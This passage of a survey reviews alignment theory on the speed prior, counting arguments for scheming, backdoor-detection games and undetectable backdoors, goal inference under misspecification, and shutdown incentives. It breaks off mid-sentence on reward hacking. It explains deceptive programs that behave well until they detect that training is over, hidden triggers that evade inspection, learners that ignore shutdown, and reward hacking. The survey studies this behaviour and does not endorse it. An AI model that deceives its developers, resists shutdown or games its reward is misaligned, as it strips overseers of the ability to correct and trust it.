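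*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews several attempts to fix this. One restricts circuits to trees, in which each gate can send its output to only one place. Different tasks then cannot share gates, so choosing the smallest tree for the whole set also chooses the smallest tree for each task. But the circuit must recalculate a value every time it needs it. If each of three successive stages uses the previous result ten times, the original calculation appears 1,000 times. Even a circuit that adds two bits normally reuses some of its results. According to the review, such trees appear too limited to generalise or to solve interesting problems.

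Another attempt was based on a toy search called dovetailing, which runs many programs in parallel, one step at a time, while it keeps adding longer ones. It tends to find programs that are fairly short and fairly fast, and the rate at which it adds programs sets the balance between shortness and speed. The aim was to find a balance under which the best search would itself use the same balance. But a slight change in the balance can abruptly change which search is best, which makes it hard to prove that such a balance exists.

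A more direct idea is to make the search write out the program it finds and to penalize only that program's running time. But if the search has access to the input, it can compute the answer without penalty and write a program that just returns that answer. If the designers hide the input, the search can no longer fit the program to the task, which was the reason for having a search.

Time limits also leave room for deception. If one hard input needs a million steps and most inputs need a thousand, a program limited to a million steps has 999,000 left over on most inputs and could use them to deceive. According to the same review, Colognese concluded that a preference for a low average running time would be more robust than one for a low maximum.

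### Combining speed with simplicity

Neural network training already favours simplicity, so in practice a preference for speed is always combined with one for simplicity. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022) therefore compares an honest program with two deceptive ones to see which a mixture of the two preferences would favour. The numbers below are illustrative and continue the robot example.

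| Program | Bits for goals and checks | Extra steps on each task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: stores the intended goal and pursues it | 500 | 0 |
| Switching: stores both goals and checks whether training is over | 530 | 100 |
| Reasoning: stores only the battery goal and works out each time why and how to behave well | 10 | 10,000 |

The switching program might check whether anyone has factored a famous 617-digit number, an event that its developers could not fake in training. It is both longer and slower than the honest program, so it loses however training weighs length against speed. Whether the honest program beats the reasoning program depends on how many steps training treats as equal to one bit. At 10 steps per bit, the 490 bits that the reasoning program saves count as 4,900 steps, and the honest program wins. At 100 steps per bit, they count as 49,000 steps, and the reasoning program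 wins.

The post suggests that developers start with very little computation per action and add more only until performance is good enough. An honest program could match whatever a deceptive one achieves with that much computation, because during training the deceptive program has to do the honest program's computation as well as its own. The author expects that storing a fact would be penalized less than rediscovering it by search under most reasonable trade-offs between program length and computation, but calls this an intuition and proposes measuring it.

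The method could fail in several ways. A program with a memory that lasts from one task to the next can work out its strategy once, store it and skip the 10,000 steps on later tasks. A system might also pick up an unintended goal early in training, before it understands its situation, and protect that goal later. The comparison assumes that a planner and its goal are separate parts, although the Sokoban networks showed that they may not be. The method also doesn't rule out goals like "move right" in CoinRun, which are simple, fast and consistent with the training data without any deception.

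*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* argues that the method probably would not work for varied tasks and large models. Each increase in computation would have to be small enough to allow the honest program before any deceptive one, and repeated training would be very expensive. The review also says that most arguments about such preferences lack formal proofs, and that it is unclear how well they apply to neural networks.

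### What training actually prefers

Christiano's argument does not apply to a network whose size is fixed before training, because the network takes the same time to run whether some of its units encode a deceptive calculation or are idle.

Developers could impose a preference for speed by choosing small networks, but this can make them less accurate on new data. As a network grows, its error on new data often falls, then rises to a peak at about the size where the network can just fit its training data, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The smallest network that fits the data would therefore be near the peak. The 2022 review suggests penalising depth instead, since networks with very different ratios of depth to width can perform equally well. But having fewer layers would limit honest reasoning as well as deceptive reasoning.

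Training's preference for simplicity also differs from that of the universal prior. Networks tend to learn smooth functions before ones that change rapidly. The rule "output 1 if the input contains an odd number of 1s" is a very short program, but its answer flips whenever any bit changes, and gradient descent struggles to learn it on long inputs. Conclusions about the shortest program may therefore not hold for the program that training finds. Even if Wilson is right that a soft preference for simple solutions explains why networks are accurate on new data, this doesn't show which of two simple goals a system will learn when both fit the data.

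### The counting argument

*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the form of a more general argument for expecting deception, which doesn't rely on any claim about the shortest program. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, a draw from the space will probably give an X.

Joe Carlsmith discussed an argument of this kind in a 2023 report on "schemers", AI systems that fake good behaviour in training to gain power later. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because many goals give it a reason to do well in training, while a system that is not a schemer has far fewer possible goals. Carlsmith also considered a related argument from simplicity, that a schemer could have whichever of these goals is simplest.

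Deceptive programs may be only slightly simpler than honest ones. The battery robot saved 490 bits because its program did not store the intended goal. But a system that has to satisfy its developers throughout training may need to represent what they want, whatever its own goal is. An honest system could then use that representation as its goal by adding a short pointer, perhaps 20 bits long, and the saving would shrink to about 10 bits.

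Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They pointed out that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks will fail on new data, which they usually don't. For example, a network might learn a yes-or-no rule by training on 900 of its 1,024 possible inputs. About 2 × 10³⁷ rules (2¹²⁴) fit the training data perfectly, and only one of them is right on all the remaining inputs. Someone who only counted rules would expect the network to do no better than chance on those inputs. If the correct rule has a regular pattern, the network often does much better.

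They also objected to treating all possibilities as equally likely, because the result depends on how one describes them. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If all side lengths are equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than 50 centimetres. If all volumes are equally likely, one in eight is that small. Goals have no natural unit of counting either. If a million scheming goals each have a weight of 1 and one honest goal has a weight of a billion, the honest goal is a thousand times more likely than all the scheming goals combined.

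One reader replied that networks generalise well partly because engineers spent years finding methods that prevent failures to generalise, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming. This weakens the comparison but doesn't restore the counting argument, which still needs a reason to think that training gives scheming goals substantial weight. A looser, "hazy" version of the argument treats the many possible routes to scheming only as a reason to take it seriously. This version doesn't assume that every goal is equally likely, so it doesn't support any particular probability of scheming.

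Hubinger argued in the discussion for counting programs, weighted by the universal prior, instead of treating goals as equal. Belrose replied that she might then agree that the result favours schemers, but that deep learning does not meaningfully resemble the universal prior. Their disagreement is therefore mostly about which solutions gradient descent tends to find, and counting goals or proving a theorem about Turing machines cannot settle it.

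Hubinger also cited an experiment in which he and colleagues trained deceptive behaviour into language models and then applied safety training. The behaviour disappeared from small models but persisted in large ones, including models that reasoned deceptively in their written chain of thought. This counts against the hope that training removes deceptive reasoning because it is wasteful. Critics answered that the result is poor evidence about whether ordinary training would produce such behaviour, because the researchers had planted it themselves.

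Belrose and Pope's criticism removes a reason to expect scheming but does not rule it out. A guarantee would need a proof that gradient descent gives no deceptive program enough weight to be selected, whatever the data. The CoinRun experiments and MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments on cheating suggest that this would be hard to prove. Small changes to the levels or the prompt altered what the systems learned, while the architecture, and with it any built-in preference for short or fast programs, stayed the same.

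## Does a restricted hypothesis class make hidden misbehaviour detectable?

Nobody has proved that training never selects a deceptive program. A more modest aim is to catch such a program when it misbehaves. Theorists have studied this using backdoors, which are planted changes that make a model behave differently on inputs containing a secret trigger and normally on almost all other inputs. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use a game to show when a defender can notice the trigger. Whether the defender can do so depends on the hypothesis class, and a smaller class makes it easier.

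### The attacker and the defender

Suppose a robot turns left (0) or right (1) at each junction, and *F* is the class of rules its architecture can express. The game has four moves.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks an original rule *f* from *F* and a distribution *D*, which determines how often each junction appears.
2. Chance picks a junction *t* from *D*. This is the trigger.
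3. The attacker picks an altered rule *g* from *F*. It must differ from *f* at the trigger, and it may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of junctions drawn from *D*.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a fresh random junction or *g* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender receives the complete rule, including every parameter, and can check what it does at as many other random junctions as it likes. A defender that guesses wins half the time. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defence method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

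The attacker must not know the trigger when choosing *f*. To see why, suppose each rule in a class turns right at exactly one of 1,048,576 equally likely junctions and left at all the others. The class's VC dimension, the measure of richness that also appears in the PAC bounds, is only 1. If the attacker knew the trigger first, *f* could be the rule that turns right there, and *g* could be a rule that turns right at some other random junction. These rules differ at just two junctions. Whether given *f* or *g*, the defender would receive a rule with one random right turn and a junction where that rule almost certainly turns left, so no method could tell the two cases apart better than guessing.

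In the actual game, the attacker has to choose *f* first. The trigger is then almost certainly a junction where *f* turns left, so *g* has to turn right there. The defender will almost never be wrong if it rejects whenever the rule turns right at the given junction.

### VC dimension and the chance of detection

For a class of VC dimension *d*, Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability at least

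max(1/2, 1 − 15*d*ε),

and that no defender can guarantee more than

max(1/2, 1 − (*d* − 1)ε/2).

The best achievable confidence is therefore 1 minus a constant times *d*ε, until it reaches the 50% that guessing gives.

To achieve the first bound, the defender predicts what the original rule would have done at the given junction and compares this with what the given rule does. The defender draws *m* − 1 random junctions, labels them with the given rule and applies a known prediction method, which is wrong about a random new junction with probability at most *d*/*m*. A larger *m* makes the prediction more accurate but also makes the sample more likely to include a junction where *f* and *g* differ. With *m* at about 1/(5ε), the probability of including one is at most one in five. The defender repeats the procedure many times with fresh samples and rejects if most of the predictions disagree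 with the given rule.

Suppose *d* is 100 and the altered rule differs on at most one junction in a million. Then *m* is 200,001, and each prediction from an uncontaminated sample is wrong with probability at most 0.05%. With enough votes, the defender rejects an original rule at most 0.1% of the time and misses an altered one at most about 0.2% of the time, so it wins at least 99.85% of games.

The proof works only if the trigger is random, because the prediction method's error rate is an average over random junctions. An attacker who could choose the trigger might pick a junction where the prediction usually fails.

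The second bound comes from an attacker who exploits the fact that a class of VC dimension 100 can label some set of 100 junctions in every possible way. The attacker makes 99 of them rare, with a probability of one in a thousand each, and gives the rest of the probability to the last one. The original rule labels the rare junctions at random. If the trigger is one of these, the altered rule reverses only that label. The result is also a random labelling, so a defender who receives a rare junction can only guess. The defender's chance of winning is therefore at most 95.05%.

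A designer who lowers the VC dimension prevents the attacker from changing one answer without changing others. This hard constraint helps even if the designer doesn't know which change to expect.

Relearning the rule many times is slow. Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defender who draws one rule at random from those that behave similarly to the given one, and rejects the input if the two rules disagree on it. This gives almost the same guarantee, with an extra logarithmic factor. They think it is more promising in practice, because a defender could approximate it by slightly varying a network's parameters instead of training a new one.

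### How rare must the change be?

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published as a companion to its paper, puts the VC dimension of a neural network at about its number of parameters. In 2019, Peter Bartlett and colleagues published more precise bounds for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The VC dimension of these networks grows as the number of parameters times the number of layers, up to logarithmic factors.

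The table compares a class of VC dimension 100 with a network of a trillion parameters, ignoring the number of layers. Accounting for the layers would make the network's figures even more demanding.

| | VC dimension 100 | VC dimension 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Some defender can guarantee 99% confidence if the change affects at most | 1 input in 150,000 | 1 input in 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| No defender can guarantee 99% if the change may affect more than | 1 input in 4,950 | 1 input in 5 × 10¹³ |
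| No defender can guarantee more than 50% if the change may affect | 1 input in 99 | 1 input in 10¹² |

For the small class, the theorem covers changes that ordinary testing could easily miss. It gives 99% confidence about the network only for changes so rare that a service receiving a billion random inputs a day would receive an affected input about once every 4,100 years.

ARC argues that this may be enough. If a deceptive model differed from a cooperative one much more often than 1/*d*, the difference would show up during training and be removed. This assumes the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The argument holds only to within orders of magnitude. Suppose developers train the trillion-parameter network on 20 trillion examples, and a change affects 1 input in 10 trillion. The change would appear twice on average, with a 14% chance of not appearing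 at all. At that frequency, the first bound guarantees nothing better than guessing, and the second rules out any guarantee above 95%.

The VC dimension determines how many examples a learner needs in the worst case, and networks usually learn from far fewer. ARC points out that a defence based on learning would benefit from this too. But the defence's theorem doesn't guarantee this better performance, so the evidence for it would be empirical.

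### A defender with limited time

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if a defender can reach any desired confidence in polynomial time, provided the change is rare enough. The rarity required may depend on the input's length and the desired confidence, but only polynomially.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can replace the slow prediction method with the fast learner. But not every efficiently defendable class is efficiently PAC learnable. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of 2ⁿ random functions on *n*-bit inputs, in which any two functions almost certainly differ on about half the inputs. No efficient learner can find the right function. The defender still wins by always accepting, because the attacker cannot find an altered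 function that rarely differs from the original.

The example is artificial, since the functions depend on an enormous shared table of random bits, but it shows that a class can rule out hidden exceptions if no two of its members agree on almost all inputs. Neural networks are far from meeting this condition, because their parameters vary almost continuously and a small adjustment often changes very few answers.

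Christiano and colleagues prove that a richer class, polynomial-size Boolean circuits, is not efficiently defendable under two cryptographic assumptions. The first is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that there is an efficient way to scramble circuits so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits with the same behaviour. The attacker can then change a circuit's answer only at the trigger, and no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing, even after examining the complete circuit.

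The only obstacle here is computing time. With 100-bit inputs, such a change affects about 1 input in 10³⁰. Even if the VC dimension were a trillion, a defender with unlimited time would lose less than once in 10¹⁶ games.

ARC notes that Boolean circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so limiting a network's size is not enough to make hidden changes efficiently detectable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as this cryptographic construction. But ARC considers it much more plausible that training could produce a trigger that is hidden because trained networks are already hard for people to interpret.

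Limiting circuit depth might make hidden misbehaviour detectable. In *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, Christiano and colleagues ask whether polynomial-size circuits are efficiently defendable if their depth grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Under a standard assumption, such circuits are not efficiently learnable, so a defence would need some method other than learning. The conference version of the paper still lists the question as open.

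An efficient defence for circuits of logarithmic depth would in principle cover, one output bit at a time, transformers that answer without intermediate steps. Such transformers can compute only functions in TC⁰, and every TC⁰ circuit has an equivalent circuit of logarithmic depth. The defence might still be far too slow in practice, and it would not cover a model that writes out a long chain of thought.

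### Reading the mechanism of a decision tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about its input, then gives an answer. Christiano and colleagues found a defence for these trees that needs no learning or extra examples. The defender runs the tree once on the given input, counts the questions and rejects the input if there are too many.

Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, each question tests a new bit of the input, and all inputs are equally likely. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 30 with probability 2⁻³⁰, because all 30 answers have to match. With at most 1,000 leaves, the total probability of reaching any leaf at depth 30 or more is less than one in a million. A random input will therefore almost never go through 30 questions in an unaltered tree.

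Suppose the attacker may change the tree's answer on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs. If the original tree reaches its answer at the trigger after 10 questions and the altered tree after 20, at most 30 bits determine both paths. Every input that matches the trigger on those bits follows the same two paths, so the trees disagree on all such inputs. These make up at least 2⁻³⁰ of all inputs, about a billion times the attacker's limit.

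To keep the change rare enough, the two depths must add up to at least 60, so at least one tree must have a depth of 30 or more at the trigger. The original tree has this depth with probability below one in a million, because the trigger was picked at random after the attacker had chosen that tree. The altered tree therefore almost always has a depth of 30 or more there, and the defender catches it. The probability of wrongly flagging the original tree is below one in a million, and so is the probability of missing the altered one.

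This also suggests a hard constraint: the designers could allow no more than 29 questions on any path. Any two trees in the class that differ at all must then differ on at least 2⁻⁵⁸ of inputs, so the attacker has no valid altered tree to choose. The constraint also prevents the trees from representing rare exceptions that their users might want.

The proof assumes that all inputs are equally likely. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually match, so inputs might often follow a path with 30 questions about them. The defence's speed also limits the proof to very rare changes. With 1,000 leaves, the proof gives 99% confidence only if the change affects fewer than 1 input in 10 billion.

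Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defence mechanistic because it examines how the model reaches its answer. They hope to find others, but a simple version fails for Boolean formulas, which combine inputs using AND and OR gates. This version flags an input if it produces an unusual combination of signals at some gate. Their colleague Thomas Read found a formula that gives the wrong answer on one of its 2ⁿ inputs without triggering the test, because every gate receives each possible combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs. The exception becomes visible only after someone rewrites the formula, so a better defence might start by rewriting it.

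### Backdoors that nobody can find by inspection

In the game, the defender judges a particular input. Certifying before release that a model contains no backdoor would be more useful, but there are strong results against this. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, describes how a malicious trainer can use a digital signature scheme to add a backdoor to any model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only query the backdoored model cannot efficiently find an input where its output differs from the original model's.

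For certain models built from random features, the backdoor stays hidden even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. The trainer can plant it by tampering only with the random numbers, while still following the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data. A rule about architecture and data would therefore not prevent the backdoor.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this to a large class of deep networks. Its backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution as honestly trained ones, so even unlimited computing time would not help an inspector tell them apart. The backdoor lets the trainer find, for any input, a very different input that the network maps to an unusually similar output. Others cannot find such pairs efficiently. Because the distributions are so close, honestly trained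 networks of this kind almost always contain such pairs too, and the malicious trainer's only advantage is knowing how to find them.

The result depends on the architecture. Vafa's MIT lecture *Backdoors in ML* (2026) lists the requirements, which include fixed-precision inputs and a random first layer that compresses the input. A designer could avoid that layer, but this would block only one known construction.

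A user may still be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, do this by exploiting regularities in the correct answers. Vafa illustrates this with a calculator that is wrong on a few sums. To add 595 and 1,431, the user picks a random number *r* and asks the calculator to add 595 + *r* and 1,431 − *r*. The user repeats this with other values of *r* and takes the most common result. A bug planted at 595 + 1,431 has no effect, because the user never enters that sum.

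The same approach works for some other functions with a known structure, such as polynomials. Whatever the model's architecture, the approach requires the right answers to follow a known pattern, and nobody has a comparable pattern for legal advice.

A more general method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an input and takes the model's most common answer. It works best when its answers rarely change between similar inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* includes a defence of this type against triggers that are small changes to an input.

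Attackers have less power if they can only corrupt training labels. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that such attackers cannot install a trigger rule that is easy to plant but infeasible to recover. The model learns the rule from labelled examples during training, so a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training run and recover the rule.

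Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn. The proof assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which may be hard to obtain. It also does not cover attackers who write to the parameters directly or tamper with the randomness, as in the undetectable constructions.

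### Where the analogy with deceptive alignment fails

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment. In this analogy, *D* is the training distribution, *f* is a fully cooperative model, *g* is a deceptive one, and the trigger is an input that makes *g* stop cooperating. They consider run-time detection appropriate because developers can monitor a model while people use it.

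They locate the flaw in the assumption that the trigger is random. A deceptive model would stop cooperating when it concluded that training was over, which would not happen at random. The trigger might be a news report from after the training period. If such a report had no chance of appearing in training, a draw from *D* would never produce it.

The defence by majority vote is especially doubtful here because it trains new models on the behaviour of the suspect one, and the worry about deceptive alignment is that ordinary training produces deceptive models. If 60% of the new models also became deceptive and stopped cooperating on the same inputs, most votes would agree with the suspect model, and adding voters would make the wrong verdict more certain. ARC raises the same concern about other methods that replace a model with a more "normal" one nearby, since a preference for simple or general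 strategies may itself favour deception.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. If a defender could recognise the calculation a model uses to infer that training has ended, detection would not depend on a random trigger. That calculation should be active when the model misbehaves and inactive on most training inputs. But they acknowledge that examples of such defences are scarce, and the depth of a path in a decision tree has no known counterpart in a large network.

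Unlike the defender in the game, developers can also observe the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had the key could easily detect the trigger. ARC suggests that training records might help developers in the same way, and proposes a version of the game in which the defender can see the attacker's computation. In another version, the attacker could choose any trigger that meets a condition that takes a lot of computation to check.

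### What an alarm leaves in place

Even a reliable alarm may be hard to use. In the example with a VC dimension of 100, the bound allows false alarms on 0.1% of ordinary inputs. A system that handled a million random inputs a day could produce 1,000 false alarms daily, and the operators would need some other way to distinguish them from real triggers.

When an alarm is correct, the operators can block the output or switch to a safer system. This limits the model's effects but doesn't remove any unsafe objective it has learned. The protection lasts only as long as the monitor keeps running and the model can't bypass it.

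The game also doesn't test whether the original rule is safe. The safe and the dangerous thermostat classes have the same VC dimension, so the theorem gives both the same bounds. A thermostat that has learned a setting of 60 degrees overheats the house every day without any trigger, and the CoinRun agents that ran to the right had no planted exception either. If either rule were the original in the game, the defender would win by accepting it.

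## What happens when a learner can represent only certain goals?

Detecting backdoors doesn't help if a system's ordinary goal is harmful. Designers could address this by writing a list of acceptable goals and letting the learner choose among them by watching people. The list is the hypothesis class, so the learner can't adopt a goal that isn't on it. But the list may also omit the goals those people actually have.

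### Confidence in a wrong goal

Inferring a person's goal from their behaviour is known as inverse reinforcement learning. The Bayesian version starts with a probability *P*(θ) for each candidate goal θ, called the prior, and updates it after observing behaviour *D*:

*P*(θ | *D*) = *P*(*D* | θ) × *P*(θ) / *P*(*D*).

The result is called the posterior. To calculate *P*(*D* | θ), the learner needs a model of how someone with the goal θ would act. A common model makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(−β × cost), where the cost depends on θ and β measures how reliably the person picks low-cost actions. At β = 0, the person acts at random. At β = 1, an action that costs 2 units less than another is about 7.4 times as likely. At very large β, the person almost always picks the lowest-cost action.

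Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee, and a woman keeps pushing the arm because she wants the cup further from her body. The robot can represent only two goals, "keep the cup close to the table" and "keep the cup away from the laptop". Each of her pushes has a probability of 0.6 under the table goal and 0.5 under the laptop goal. If the two goals start out equally likely, the odds in favour of the table goal after 10 pushes are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1. After 50 pushes they are about 9,100 to 1, so the robot is 99.99% certain of a goal she doesn't have.

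If the list had included her real goal, and that goal gave each push a probability of 0.9, it would have beaten the table goal by about 640 million to 1. The pushes were therefore strong evidence against the table goal, but the calculation did not reflect this because it only compares the candidates on the list with each other.

The statistician Robert Berk analysed the general case in 1966. If a Bayesian learner's hypothesis class leaves out the truth, the learner normally becomes certain, as data accumulate, of the candidate whose predictions are closest to the real behaviour, or of a set of candidates if several are equally close. The closest candidate is the one that gives the real behaviour the highest average log probability. This average is ln 0.6 = −0.51 for the table goal and ln 0.5 = −0.69 for the laptop goal. With enough pushes, even this small difference leads the learner to settle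 on the table goal.

Like the agnostic PAC guarantee, this ensures only that the learner picks the best available candidate, which may still be harmful. The table goal might predict her pushes quite well and still lead the robot to swing hot coffee across her lap.

### Experiments with a robot arm

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this problem with people and a seven-jointed robot arm. They first asked 12 people to push the arm once while it carried a cup, to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then calculated what the robot would have learned from each push if it could represent only some of these features. Pushes aimed at a missing feature still changed the other features noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have drawn false conclusions.

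Their remedy treats β as unknown. It compares the effort of the actual push, ‖*u*‖², with the smallest effort, ‖*u\**‖², that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The estimate is

β = *k* / (2 × (‖*u*‖² − ‖*u\**‖²)),

where *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, here taken as 7 for the seven joints. If the actual effort is 10 and the smallest is 9, β is 3.5. If the smallest is only 2, β is about 0.44. A push straight down is an efficient way to move the cup towards the table, so it gives a high β. A mostly sideways push lowers the cup inefficiently and gives a low β, which suggests that the person wanted something else.

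The robot uses this estimate to calculate the probability *p* that a goal on its list explains the push. It then changes the weights on its features by roughly *p* times the usual amount, so it learns as usual when *p* is 1 and ignores the push when *p* is 0.

To test this, Bobu and colleagues ran a study with 12 participants who had no experience with the robot. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot could represent the relevant feature in one of the two tasks but not the other. Each participant tried both ordinary learning and the new method, in random order and without knowing how either worked.

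When the feature was missing, the new method brought the arm significantly closer to the desired path (p-value 0.001). When the feature was present, the methods did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but they did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This is as one would expect, because a robot that ignores a push avoids learning something false from it but still does not learn what the person wanted.

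*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to full demonstrations. Twelve people guided the arm by hand from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list had 19 goals, each a different weighting of smooth movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not on the list, the robot had low confidence in all 19 goals.

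In other tests, the method gave high confidence to a wrong goal and low confidence to a correct one. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the laptop goal. It became less confident after the researchers added the other participants' demonstrations. In another test, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The ideal path under the robot's definition drops to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor match even though the goal was on the list.

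According to Bobu and colleagues, the main limitation is that a robot that can represent many goals can nearly always find one that fits what it has seen. It then needs much more data, from more varied situations, to notice that the right goal is missing. The designer therefore faces a trade-off, because letting the robot represent more goals makes it less likely that the person's goal is missing but harder to detect when it is.

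Bobu and colleagues suggest that when a robot detects a missing goal, it could stop and ask for clarification if it is working jointly with someone, or discard the person's input and carry on if it is assisting at close quarters. Discarding the input is risky if the missing goal concerns the person's safety. In the coffee example, the robot would stop misreading the woman's pushes but would still carry the cup too close to her.

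### Wrong assumptions about the person's options

A learner that can represent every goal can still infer the wrong one if it is mistaken about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its bright packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger bag will infer that they like bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

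Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which routes a person considered. They simulated people in four grids that contained lava. Each person demonstrated the best route they had considered, and the robot used it to infer how much they cared about lava and time, while assuming they had chosen from a different set of routes. The researchers compared five kinds of mismatch between the two sets, with 24 cases of each, and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that had the correct set.

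The median loss was zero for every kind, because the robot's mistake often didn't change what it did. The average loss was highest when the best route was only in the robot's set and each set contained routes that the other lacked. That average was 2.06, and the next highest was 0.23. The largest single loss was 24.7.

These large losses can occur when the person's route is the worst in the robot's set. For example, the person may know only two bad routes and choose the one with slightly less lava. If every other route in the robot's set is shorter and has less lava, the robot infers that the person likes lava and long walks. It then chooses nearly the opposite of the right goal, even though the right goal is on its list.

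Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of assumed options. When that set included everything the person considered, and the person had considered the best option, the mismatch helped slightly on average. But the peanut shopper never considered the best option, so a larger set would not have prevented that mistake.

### Goals that leave no reason to shut down

Some researchers hoped that a learner uncertain about its goal would accept being switched off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that such a learner treats a person's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better.

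Suppose being off is worth 0 and the learner's list has two equally likely goals. Carrying on is worth 5 under one goal and −5 under the other. The person presses the switch 90% of the time if carrying on would be harmful and 10% of the time if it would not. After a press, the harmful case has a probability of 0.9, so carrying on has an expected value of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4, and the learner does better by stopping.

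If the second goal instead makes carrying on worth 1, the expected value of carrying on stays between 1 and 5 whatever the person does, so the learner never has a reason to stop. Even if carrying on is really worth −5 to the person, pressing the switch won't stop the learner.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presented scenarios in which a programmer's mistakes in writing the reward function remove the incentive to follow a shutdown command. Carey argued for systems that obey such commands under weaker assumptions. For example, it might be enough for one small, verified module to be correct, instead of the whole prior and every reward on the list.

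A designer could try to avoid the problem by making the learner more uncertain about rewards, but *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that too much of this uncertainty can make a system perform worse. Researchers have also disagreed about whether it is a flaw for a learner to weigh a shutdown command as evidence. A learner with an accurate list of possible goals could recognise when someone has pressed the switch by mistake, but one with an inaccurate list might treat a correct command as a mistake.

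*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that maximises the total of a single reward. The agent can switch itself off, after which its reward is always 0, or rewire its reward to a constant more than twice the normal maximum. The paper proves that no single reward function can satisfy five established criteria for corrigibility (not resisting shutdown or correction) in every such setting.

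The paper's alternative is to give the agent several separate rewards in strict order of priority. The agent compares its options on the safety rewards first and uses the task reward only to choose among options that are equally good on those. This is a hard constraint on how the agent combines its goals, because no amount of task reward can make up for a loss of safety reward. The designers still have to define the safety rewards correctly.

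### Why a longer list is not enough

Adding more candidate goals may put the right one on a learner's list, but the learner may still be unable to identify it, because many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it lead to the same behaviour.

The model of human choice in the robot experiments is a simple example. The probability of an action depends on β multiplied by the weights in the goal, so doubling every weight and halving β doesn't change any prediction. Bobu and colleagues removed this ambiguity by fixing the overall size of the weights. The ambiguity would have been harmless anyway, since doubling every weight doesn't change which path is best.

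Reversing the signs of β and all the weights also leaves every prediction the same, but it reverses the preferences the robot infers. A shopper who always buys apples instead of crisps may prefer apples, or may prefer crisps and choose badly every time. A robot that believes the second explanation will bring crisps, even if the shopper prefers apples. The usual model excludes that explanation by requiring β to be at least 0, an assumption about people that the robot can't learn from their purchases.

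People make systematic mistakes. Someone who smokes every day may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing, and watching them smoke for another year would not show which is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a preference for simple explanations does not remove the ambiguity. Such a preference does little to rule out the crisps explanation, which is barely longer than the apples explanation. It needs only an extra minus sign in the goal and another in the description of the shopper.

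More varied data can resolve some ambiguities. In the robot experiments, a path that avoided both the laptop and the person's body was consistent with either goal, but other paths distinguished the two. A wrong model of how people choose is harder to correct. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this error from a missing goal, so designers cannot tell from low confidence which of the two to fix.

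### Which wrong rewards are safe to maximise?

A learner that can't identify the exact goal might still find one that is close enough. A proxy is the reward it uses in place of the true one. Reward hacking occurs when a system increases the proxy at the expense of the true reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave this idea a formal definition. They call two reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

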